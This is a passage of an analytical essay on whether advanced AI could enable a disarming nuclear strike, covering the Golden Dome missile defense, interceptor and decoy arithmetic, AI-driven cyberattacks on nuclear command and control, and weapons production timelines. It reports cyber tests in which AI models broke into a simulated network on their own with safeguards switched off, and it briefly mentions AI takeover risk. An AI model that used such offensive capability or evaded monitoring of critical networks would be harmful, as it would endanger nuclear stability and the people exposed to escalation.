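The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 new interceptors with several kill vehicles each, for more than half a billion dollars per interceptor, including development. Motor problems delayed the interceptor by 18 months, but it has since passed two important tests, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

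Israel's missile defenses have a better record, but Lamb and Grego (2025) explain in *Golden Dome* why they are a poor guide to defending against a nuclear arsenal. Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it engages. In 2024, with warning and time to prepare, Israel and its allies stopped 70 to 80 percent of Iran's medium-range missiles. Those missiles carried conventional explosives, so a few misses were tolerable. Stopping 80 percent of 30 nuclear warheads would still let six through.

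### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a national defense against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including China and Russia. The program is now called Golden Dome, and its head, General Michael Guetlein, is giving priority to the narrower goal of defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems. The second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology such as lasers.

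The most controversial part of Golden Dome is a layer of interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase. Twelve companies passed ground tests of interceptor components in 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The program's first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

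Congress provided $24 billion for missile defense in a special budget act in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. Trump requested about $17 billion more for Golden Dome for 2027, but most of it was to come through another special budget bill, which the Senate's Republican leader thought unlikely to materialize. In November 2026, appropriators cut the request in a draft bill, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

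Cost estimates differ widely, largely because they describe different systems. Guetlein's is $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system that would carry out Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated in 2025 that the cost over 20 years could be from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on how much the system had to stop. Guetlein says that outside analysts have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

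Even the $1.2 trillion system might not stop a major attack by China or Russia. The orbital layer would account for 60 percent of its cost.

### Why a space-based layer needs so many satellites

Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of them are too far away to reach a missile when it takes off. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) uses this fact to estimate how many interceptors a defender needs.

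In a simplified version of their calculation, a Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds, the defense takes 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometers per second. The interceptor can travel 640 kilometers in the remaining 160 seconds of the burn, so it covers a circle of about 1.29 million square kilometers. But the satellites are spread over a band around the Earth that reaches as far north as China's northernmost silos and equally far south, an area of about 344 million square kilometers. Dividing the area of the band by the area of the circle gives 267 satellites for each missile. Ten missiles launched together from the same place would require 2,670 satellites.

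The attacker can raise the number of satellites the defender needs by making its missiles burn faster. If the engines burn for only 100 seconds, the interceptor can travel just 280 kilometers, and the defender needs about 1,400 satellites per missile. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that such a missile would be only 5 percent heavier.

AI could help by shortening the 30-second delay, but even with no delay, the defender would still need about 685 satellites for each fast-burning missile. Stein and colleagues also warn that a 15-second delay would leave no time for a real decision, so the system might attack a civilian rocket.

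Published estimates for the whole layer vary with the type of missile, the area defended and the speed of the interceptors. The budget office's figure comes from SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Satellites | Satellites per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and Grego | 4, liquid-fueled | 1,600 | 400 |
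| Congressional Budget Office | 10 | 7,800 | 780 |
| Stein and colleagues | 4, fast-burning | Over 5,000 | Over 1,250 |
| Lamb and Grego | 10, solid-fueled | 40,000 | 4,000 |

These figures are for one interceptor per missile, with no spares, at least in the estimates by Lamb and Grego and by Stein and colleagues. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. Air resistance would bring the interceptors down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000, according to Army Recognition.

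The speed of the launches matters too. In the first example, a satellite crosses the circle in under three minutes, and others then take its place. If a submarine fired one missile a minute, as Pimpale assumes, fresh interceptors would have time to arrive. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in less than four minutes.

### What AI could improve

AI would most clearly help by lowering production costs. Pimpale thinks that AI and cheap reusable rockets could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, with half spent on launch and half on the interceptors, which would cost $100,000 each. The budget office assumes $22 million per satellite, according to the space news outlet Payload. At that price, 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion before launch.

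Pimpale's price looks too low, but his argument does not depend on it. Stein and colleagues consider $1.3 million per interceptor a best case, without assuming any help from AI. At that price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $130 billion. Launching them would add $50 billion if each weighed a metric ton and launch cost $500 per kilogram. Replacing them every five years would cost about $36 billion a year, which the United States could afford. The cost-exchange ratio would still matter, because a rival might be able to make the interceptors useless for less than the United States spent on them.

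AI could also improve guidance. Current kill vehicles use designs from the 1990s, and much of their performance depends on software. If better guidance raised an interceptor's chance of hitting a warhead from 55 to 90 percent, two interceptors would be as effective as six are now.

Telling warheads from decoys is harder. The kill vehicle can see objects near the warhead only in the last minute or so before impact, and it compares them with a stored description of what the warhead should look like. AI could combine the kill vehicle's sensor data with data from radars and satellites, and might detect small differences in how objects spin or cool. But rejecting decoys risks rejecting a real warhead.

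Suppose 30 warheads arrive with 150 decoys, and the defender fires six of today's interceptors at each object. The defender needs 1,080 interceptors. If AI rejects 80 percent of the decoys, 60 objects remain and the defender needs only 360. But if the AI also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the warheads, the defender has a 45 percent chance of letting at least one through without firing at it.

Nobody can measure that 2 percent beforehand, because the defender has little real data on the enemy's decoys. The enemy can test some of them indoors, out of sight of satellites. AI trained on simulated decoys would learn only the kinds that the simulation's designers had imagined, and the Pentagon's testing office has said that its simulations lag behind realistic threats. Espionage could supply some of the missing information, but the enemy could change its decoys afterward.

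Pimpale's best answer is to disturb the objects with lasers instead of only looking at them. A laser pulse vaporizes a little of an object's surface, which pushes a light balloon off course but barely moves a heavy warhead. The defender would not need to know in advance what the decoy looked like. This seems more promising than better image recognition, but no country has built such a system, and an attacker could respond with heavier decoys or by putting its warheads inside balloons.

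### Stopping only what survives a first strike

In Pimpale's plan, missile defense has to stop only the warheads that survive a first strike. A defense that stops 99 percent of warheads would let about six through if China fired its whole stockpile of 620. If a first strike had reduced China to 30 working warheads, the same defense would have a 74 percent chance of stopping them all. Thirty is roughly the most that CSIS expects to survive a first strike in the 2030s, even on high alert.

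The required interception rate is still very high. At 90 percent, three of the 30 warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be 4 percent. The attacker would need a 99.9 percent interception rate to have a 97 percent chance of losing no cities. Even one warhead getting through would make the attack a catastrophic mistake by McGeorge Bundy's standard.

Pimpale points out that the survivors would be scattered, might be unable to coordinate and would probably have few weapons for attacking satellites. Each truck has only one missile, so trucks are easier to stop in the boost phase than a submarine, which can fire many from one place. By Lamb and Grego's figure of 4,000 satellites per solid-fueled missile, Pimpale's 100,000 satellites could engage 25 missiles at once. If the attacker wanted two shots at each missile, the number would fall to 12, about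 as many as one Chinese submarine carries.

This combination of first strike and defense already influences Chinese planning. The American Physical Society notes that the United States could have hundreds of ship-based interceptors able to attempt midcourse defense, far more than the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. In a 2020 test, an interceptor of this type hit an intercontinental-range target, though under favorable conditions. The ship-based interceptors are as vulnerable to decoys as those in Alaska, but a cautious Chinese planner could not assume that they would fail.

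The argument for combining a first strike with missile defense is stronger than the argument for a complete shield. AI could plausibly make it affordable to intercept a few missiles launched from trucks that survived the strike. To stop a submarine's whole salvo, including decoys, the attacker would have to trust a defense it had never tested against a real salvo.

### Ways around a shield

A state that doubts its missiles will get through can choose other weapons. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a rocket and maneuver through the upper atmosphere, below the reach of midcourse interceptors. They are heavy, so Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads, by Pimpale's figures. Sarmat is also supposed to be able to fly over the South Pole, avoiding radars that face north. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider that traveled partly in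 orbit. All of these weapons launch on large rockets, so orbital interceptors could attack them during the boost phase.

Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo about 24 meters long, would avoid missile defense. It is designed to explode off an enemy's coast. Pimpale doubts it is much of a threat, because it can reach only coastal targets and the defender could wait for it with sonar and torpedoes. But Russia claims it can travel at up to 100 knots, faster than ordinary torpedoes, so the defender would have to intercept it from ahead. An attacker would also have to find the submarines that carry it.

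The Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, in theory, unlimited range. It could take a long route around defenses, but it is slow enough for ordinary air defenses to shoot down if they detect it. Vladimir Putin announced successful tests of both weapons in October 2025. They matter in a US-China rivalry because a state seeking nuclear primacy would have to disarm Russia too, and because China could build similar ones.

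A state could also smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory in a shipping container or a small boat. When a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer in 1946 what instrument could find an atomic bomb hidden in a city, he answered a screwdriver, to open every crate. AI might help customs officers choose which crates to open. The larger problem is keeping control of the bomb. To be useful for retaliation, it would have to be in place before the war, and its discovery could start one. The state would have to trust its guards, and it could deter an attack only by hinting that the bomb existed, which would prompt a search. Smuggling is therefore a poor substitute for submarines, but a government that expected to lose its submarines might try it.

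### Chinese and Russian reactions

In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing and criticized its plans for weapons in space. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the project would increase the risk of space becoming a battlefield and urged the United States to abandon it. Russia's foreign ministry was more critical than the Kremlin's spokesman, who at first called the project a sovereign matter for the United States but said it would require new talks on strategic stability.

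Governments have reasons to exaggerate such complaints, so their weapons are better evidence of what they fear. Both countries have tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and Russia has deployed lasers to blind the satellites that look for its missile trucks. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, December 2026) reported that China had tested a satellite-based weapon.

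If a lagging state feared its rival's orbital shield, it could attack the shield's first satellites instead of the rival's data centers. Such an attack might kill nobody, which would make nuclear retaliation less likely. But it could also damage the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack, and so look like the start of one.

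## Whether AI-driven cyberattack can stop a retaliatory order

An attacker that could not find every missile or shoot down those that survived might still escape retaliation if the order to fire never arrived. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to bring this about. It could also matter sooner than better sensors or missile defense, because a better AI model can run on existing computers.

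### What nuclear command and control consists of

U.S. satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track the missile. Satellites and radars rely on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Officers at command posts judge whether an attack is under way and advise the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order then travels by landline, radio and satellite to silos, bombers and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 systems in the whole network.

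Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that the NC3 network must meet an "always/never" requirement, meaning it must always carry out a president's order to launch and never allow a launch without one. These two goals can conflict. A system that shut down whenever it detected tampering would be good at preventing unauthorized launches, but an attacker could block retaliation by tampering with it.

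### Why losing contact for an hour could matter

Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would mainly give the rest of a disarming strike more time. How much that time helps depends on the weapons.

Suppose American missiles would take 30 minutes to reach China's silos, and China's new satellites would alert a command center four minutes after launch. Chinese leaders would have 26 minutes to decide, send the order and fire. If an intruder delayed the alert by 20 minutes, they would have six minutes, and China would probably lose the missiles in its silos.

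Mobile launchers need an order to leave their garrisons, so a crew that never received one would still be at a known location an hour later. Chinese crews would also need orders to collect their warheads from storage, so an intruder would have more messages to interfere with.

A submarine at sea can still carry out a retaliatory order that arrives a day late. Delaying the order by an hour therefore helps an attacker only against weapons that it can find and destroy within that hour.

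Faulty equipment caused a similar failure in 2010, when launch officers in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force at the time, for nearly an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

### What AI can do by December 2026

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. In April the institute had reported that an AI model had for the first time completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network into which the testers had built a weak route. Although Zero Energy had no such route, the two Astra models, both made by OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed.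 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute that tested them had not seen in its earlier tests. Building their own tools matters for attacks on nuclear networks because these rely partly on unfamiliar equipment that ordinary hacking tools do not fit.

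But the test provides little evidence about whether the models could get into an isolated military network and stay there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Getting that foothold may be the hardest part of attacking an isolated network. The test network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, but this matters less here because a government could train a model without them.

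The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenges rated "Elite".

The pace of improvement may worry a government more than any single result. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded the trend.

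### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but now plan to adopt the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

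The announcement does not show that anyone can break into a nuclear command network. Only a small group knows whether any such network uses the affected algorithms. American launch crews also check orders against preprinted codes locked in safes, and no advance in mathematics would reveal those codes.

Broken encryption would probably help spies more than saboteurs, because an attacker can block a message without reading it. A state that had recorded its rival's encrypted messages for years might be able to read them and learn how the network works or where submarines patrol. That would weaken the case against a disarming strike, much of which depends on keeping such information secret.

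### How states protect the network

Keeping the network off the internet is the most obvious protection, but it is not a complete defense. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But the operation took years to prepare, and security researchers discovered the malware in 2010 after it had spread beyond the plant.

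States also build many ways to send the same order. American aircraft can relay orders to submarines if command posts on the ground fail, and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each of 20 channels. The chance of blocking all 20 is only 12 percent if the channels fail independently, but it could be as high as 90 percent if they all run the same faulty software.

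Variety is therefore as important as the number of channels. The United States has much of this variety by accident, because its network is what Cortino and Murphy call a "patchwork" that grew over decades. Until 2019, part of it used eight-inch floppy disks. Old equipment offers some protection because few outsiders understand it, but an AI that could work out unfamiliar systems would reduce that protection. The Pentagon is now replacing much of the network and moving towards internet-like connections. This should remove some old flaws, but it could also introduce a single flaw that an attacker could use against many systems.

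AI can help defenders too. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun using it to protect nuclear command and control from cyberattack, though nuclear operations are not the Pentagon's priority for AI. For now, attackers may benefit more. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The problem seems likely to be worse for nuclear networks, because a defensive AI could block a genuine order by disconnecting the wrong machine.

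### Orders that work without communications

A state can also arrange to retaliate even if its communications fail. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the captain of each missile submarine, who keeps it in a safe and opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state. To decide whether this has happened, the captain reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may order the captain to retaliate or to hold fire, or it may leave the choice to the captain.

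If an attacker cut London off from its submarines, the decision whether to retaliate would therefore depend on a letter the attacker had not read. A long enough silence could even cause the retaliation the attack was meant to prevent, if a captain took it to mean that Britain had been destroyed.

Russia has a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be dead. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a less automatic system, which leaders activate in a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the military command, officers in a deep bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to Russia's missiles. On that account, a cyberattack alone would not set it off, but a cyberattack followed by a nuclear strike could. The United States once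 had similar command rockets, and some American analysts have proposed a modern, AI-based counterpart to Perimeter.

China has not disclosed any equivalent. Its leaders insist on tight political control and would find it hard to accept one, so cutting their communications might do more damage than cutting Britain's or Russia's.

### What the attacker would have to get right

An intruder who breaks in early has to stay hidden until the day of the attack. If the defenders have, say, a 5 percent chance each month of finding an intruder in any one network, the chance of staying hidden there for two years is 29 percent. If the plan requires access to five networks and the discoveries are independent, the chance of staying hidden in all five for that long is about 0.2 percent.

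AI could help an attacker most by shortening the time it must stay hidden. If AI could break in within days of the planned strike, the attacker might need to stay hidden for only a month, and its chance of doing so in all five networks would rise to 77 percent. The Zero Energy results make such speed look possible on an ordinary network once an attacker is inside, but they do not show that AI could get into an isolated network on demand.

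The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, and a copy might lack recently installed equipment or channels that the rival kept in reserve. Once the attack began, the attacker would not know whether silence meant that the order had failed or that a submarine captain was waiting.

### How discovery could start a war

A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear network may be unable to tell whether the intruder plans to study the system or disable it, since both may require much the same access. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that an attack on nuclear command and control would be highly escalatory, although they were referring mainly to weapons in space. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to such an attack.

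An intruder may not be looking for nuclear systems. Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional communications, and the department wants to use commercial systems for some of the work. A rival that broke into these shared systems to prepare for a conventional war over Taiwan could seem to be preparing for a nuclear war.

The discovery should be less alarming if such spying is common. Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 2 percent chance that their rival will attack today. They have a 90 percent chance of finding the rival in their network if it is about to attack, and a 30 percent chance if it is not, because it spies on them anyway. Finding an intruder should then raise their estimate of the chance of attack from 2 to about 6 percent. But if the chance of finding a rival that is not about to attack is only 1 percent, the same discovery should raise their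 estimate to about 65 percent.

If AI makes intrusion routine, finding an intruder will be weaker evidence that an attack is coming. The dangerous period may be early on, when states find intruders more often than they expect and have not yet learned that this is weak evidence of an attack.

### Whether suspicion makes a state cautious or hasty

A state that suspects an intrusion has reason to doubt both its warnings of an attack and its ability to order a response. Doubt about warnings favors caution. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not trust the new system and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he reported the alarm as false. Leaders who know that an intruder could fake a warning have a similar reason to wait for confirmation.

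A leader who doubts that communications will still work in an hour has a reason to order a launch now, or to let commanders fire without an order, despite the risk of an unauthorized launch.

How long the state can wait before launching its weapons probably determines which doubt matters more. The United States and Britain can be cautious because their submarines would survive a first strike. A state that relies on launch on warning, as China may come to do, has only minutes to decide. But while most of its warheads are in storage, China could not launch much of its arsenal quickly even if its leaders panicked. China's fastest response to a suspected intrusion would be to load and disperse its missiles, which the United States might mistake for preparation to fire.

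Diplomacy has not dealt with this danger. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not ban either country from hacking the other's command network. A promise not to do so would be very hard to verify.

Fear of intrusion may also be harder to relieve than fear of losing missiles, because a government can count its decoys and submarines but cannot prove that nobody is in its network. It can make an intrusion matter less by relying on weapons that can wait days for an order. China would need quieter submarines that regularly go to sea with armed missiles, and its leaders would have to give captains more authority than they have usually been willing to give.

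## How long it takes to turn AGI into fielded weapons, and to counter them

A state that has just built AGI still has the missiles, satellites and submarines it had the day before. AI can change cyberwarfare quickly because a better model runs on existing computers. For almost everything else in a disarming strike, the state must design new equipment, make it in large numbers and learn to use it. This takes years, and its rival can use that time to protect its own nuclear forces or attack before the new weapons exist.

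### From a design to a usable weapon

The table divides an imaginary weapons program into stages. The durations are invented.

| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineering, software, paperwork | Facts that only experiments can supply | 3 | 0.3 |
| Testing | Planning tests, analyzing results | Building and flying prototypes | 2 | 1.2 |
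| Production | Factory planning, quality control | Construction, machine tools, materials, practical know-how | 3 | 2 |
| Deployment | Scheduling and logistics | Rocket launches, construction at bases | 1 | 0.8 |
| Training | Simulators, operational plans | Rehearsals by crews and commanders | 1 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 10 | 5 |

In this example, AI makes design ten times faster but the whole program only twice as fast. Even if design took no time, the program would last 4.7 years. Pimpale points to the general rule, Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster and the rest continues at the old pace, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. When design is 30 percent of the work, even infinitely fast design makes the program only about 1.4 times faster.

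A state in a hurry can overlap the stages, for instance by building the factory while still testing the prototype. This saves time if the design works, but if the tests reveal a serious fault, the state may have to rebuild the factory.

Engineering schedules also don't include the time a leader needs to trust a weapon enough to order an attack with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania gives an example from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew.

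### Fast and slow programs

The US Navy started the Polaris missile program at the end of 1956 and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in November 1960. To save time, the builders cut apart an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for 16 missiles. SpaceX announced Starlink in January 2015, launched its first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019 and passed 1,000 within two years. SpaceX had its own reusable rockets and could tolerate losing some satellites.

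Recent American nuclear programs have been much slower. In 2016 the Air Force asked companies for bids on the Sentinel, its next land-based missile. It planned to field the missile from 2029 but now expects to do so in the early 2030s. In 2024 the Pentagon put the program's cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the earlier estimate, mainly because of the silos, launch centers and cables. The Navy began planning the *Columbia*-class submarine around 2010 and expects the first one to go on patrol in about 2030 or 2031.

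AI could remove some of the paperwork and redesign that cause such delays. It would help less with a shortage of welders or with silos that need new concrete. Polaris and Starlink were developed quickly partly because their builders could reuse a submarine hull and a rocket, respectively.

Polaris also shows that hurrying can produce faulty weapons. By the mid-1960s American weapon designers feared that most warheads of one type on the submarines would fail to explode. The submarines probably deterred the Soviet Union anyway, because Soviet leaders did not know about the fault. A disarming strike, however, has to work, so a hidden fault would be disastrous for the attacker. Haste is therefore riskier for a state building a first-strike force than for one repairing its deterrent.

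### How soon the AI itself might arrive

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the AI it requires could arrive several years earlier.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR combined many test results into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026.

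The "AI 2027" forecasters brought their dates forward mainly because of this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI's contribution alone now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

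Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. If the necessary AI arrived at the start of 2028, preparations would finish between 2030 and 2033. His own dates for the AI's arrival imply that they would finish between 2034 and 2043.

But forecasts of this kind have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November his group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Other forecasters disagree widely. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026)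 reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain skeptical. A government that based its defense plans on these forecasts would have had to revise those plans several times in 2026.

Such AI would not by itself give any state the lead that Pimpale's argument requires. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

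### Pimpale's estimate of two to five years

Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two, a system for finding submarines two to four years, and missile defense three to five. He thinks new submarines would take five to seven years at best, even if AI did nearly all the design work, but an attacker could manage without them. The United States already plans to launch its first satellites for tracking moving vehicles in 2028, and Pimpale thinks the United States and China could both have continuous radar coverage by 2030.

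His times are short, but Polaris and Starlink make them look possible for a single high-priority project. The attacker needs several such projects to succeed at once. Suppose the systems for tracking launchers, finding submarines and intercepting missiles each have a 70 percent chance of being ready within five years. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three will be ready in time is 34 percent. If the projects share a bottleneck, such as rocket launches, they are more likely to succeed or fail together.

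The attacker would then need months to coordinate submarines, bombers, missiles and cyberattacks. If the plan leaked during that time, the rival might disperse its forces. James Fearon doubts that AGI could quickly reorganize large institutions, and his doubt applies to this coordination as much as to production. The two-to-five-year estimate therefore seems to be a better guess of when the equipment could exist than of when a leader could use it.

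### Whether AI could speed up industry itself

Factories would be less of a bottleneck if AI and robots could build more of them. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if machines did all the physical work. Using official tables of what each American industry buys from the others, he finds that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. The research organization Forethought, which interviewed him, says his estimate holds even under heavy regulation.

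Doubling production each year would matter a great deal to an attacker. Suppose a state makes 10,000 orbital interceptors in its first year. At a constant rate, it would need ten years to make 100,000. If its output doubled each year, it would have 70,000 after three years and 150,000 after four.

But Binder counts time from when the economy is fully automated, and the state would first have to build the robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe an earlier phase in which AI directs human workers, which could begin sooner because it needs no new machines. They also discuss much faster growth later, with doubling times as short as a week, and how natural resources could limit it. Pimpale's time estimates do not rely on any of this, so a robot boom would shorten them.

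Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows. China might do so if it obtained nearly equal AI soon after the United States built AGI, since it starts with more factories. The United States would then have only a short time in which its lead in AI also gave it a lead in weapons.

### What China can do in the same years

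Researchers discovered China's new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, and the Pentagon thinks China finished building them in 2022. Years later, only about a third of the silos seem to hold missiles. But even the empty ones have given an attacker more targets to hit since they were finished.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says China is on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. At roughly 100 a year, China would add 200 to 500 warheads during the two to five years that Pimpale allows the attacker. The additional warheads would improve its deterrent only if China stopped keeping nearly all its warheads in storage.

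Pimpale thinks China could protect its mobile launchers within months by covering their patrol routes with metal mesh that blocks radar, hanging cloth over the mesh to block cameras, and deploying decoys. China could also send more of its six missile submarines to sea within weeks, but it could not keep most of them there for long without neglecting maintenance and training. Building quieter submarines would take years.

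| Attacker's project | Time to build | Defender's quickest answer | Time needed | Slower answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that track mobile launchers | At least 1–2 years | Nets, cloth and decoys | Months | Tunnels and closed roads, taking years |
| System for finding submarines | 2–4 years | Different patrol routes and more boats at sea | Weeks | New submarines, 5–7 years |
| Missile defense | 3–5 years | Keeping more existing warheads ready to fire | Months | More missiles and better decoys, taking years |

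The times for the attacker, the nets and the new submarines are Pimpale's, and the others are rough guesses.

### Whether the defender can keep up

Let *b* be the time the attacker needs to build a weapon, *d* the time before its rival notices the project, and *r* the time the rival needs to counter it. If *d* + *r* is greater than *b*, the rival is exposed for *d* + *r* − *b*.

Suppose tracking satellites take two years to build. If China notices after one year and needs six months to put up nets, it finishes six months before the satellites are ready. If the attacker hides the satellites' purpose for three years, China is exposed for a year and a half. If a submarine search system takes three years to build and China's only counter is a new submarine that takes six, China would be exposed for three years even if it started on the same day as the attacker.

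Secrecy could therefore help the attacker as much as speed could. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt Starlink for radar. The satellites already cover most of the world and can receive weak signals, but they cannot produce the strong pulses that radar needs. Later versions could include a radar transmitter, or another satellite could supply the pulses. China might do the same with Qianfan, its own planned network. Such a project would be hard to hide, but the rival might still notice it much later than it would notice a new constellation of military satellites.

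Pimpale argues that better AI would let the leading state answer each countermeasure quickly. This is plausible for software. An attacker could retrain its image-recognition system overnight, but it could not change the sensors on satellites already in orbit. The defender would also have AI, perhaps less than a year behind the attacker's.

As detection improved, the defender would need sealed tunnels, roads closed to other traffic, and electric launchers that give off less heat. Pimpale thinks this would eventually turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. He compares it to the Carter administration's 1979 plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, which the Reagan administration abandoned in 1981.

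A fixed system of shelters could still preserve some ability to retaliate. Suppose China hid 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters. If the United States held back half its deployed warheads for Russia and aimed the other 885 at different shelters, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, about 20 launchers would survive. That would also leave no warheads for the silos. But China would need years to build the shelters, and it would have to keep American spies from learning which ones held launchers.

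A state without AGI can probably adapt its land-based forces fast enough if it sees the danger coming. Mobile missiles, China's main means of retaliation, are also the weapons it can protect most quickly. Its submarines are harder to protect.

### Launch on warning and dispersed authority

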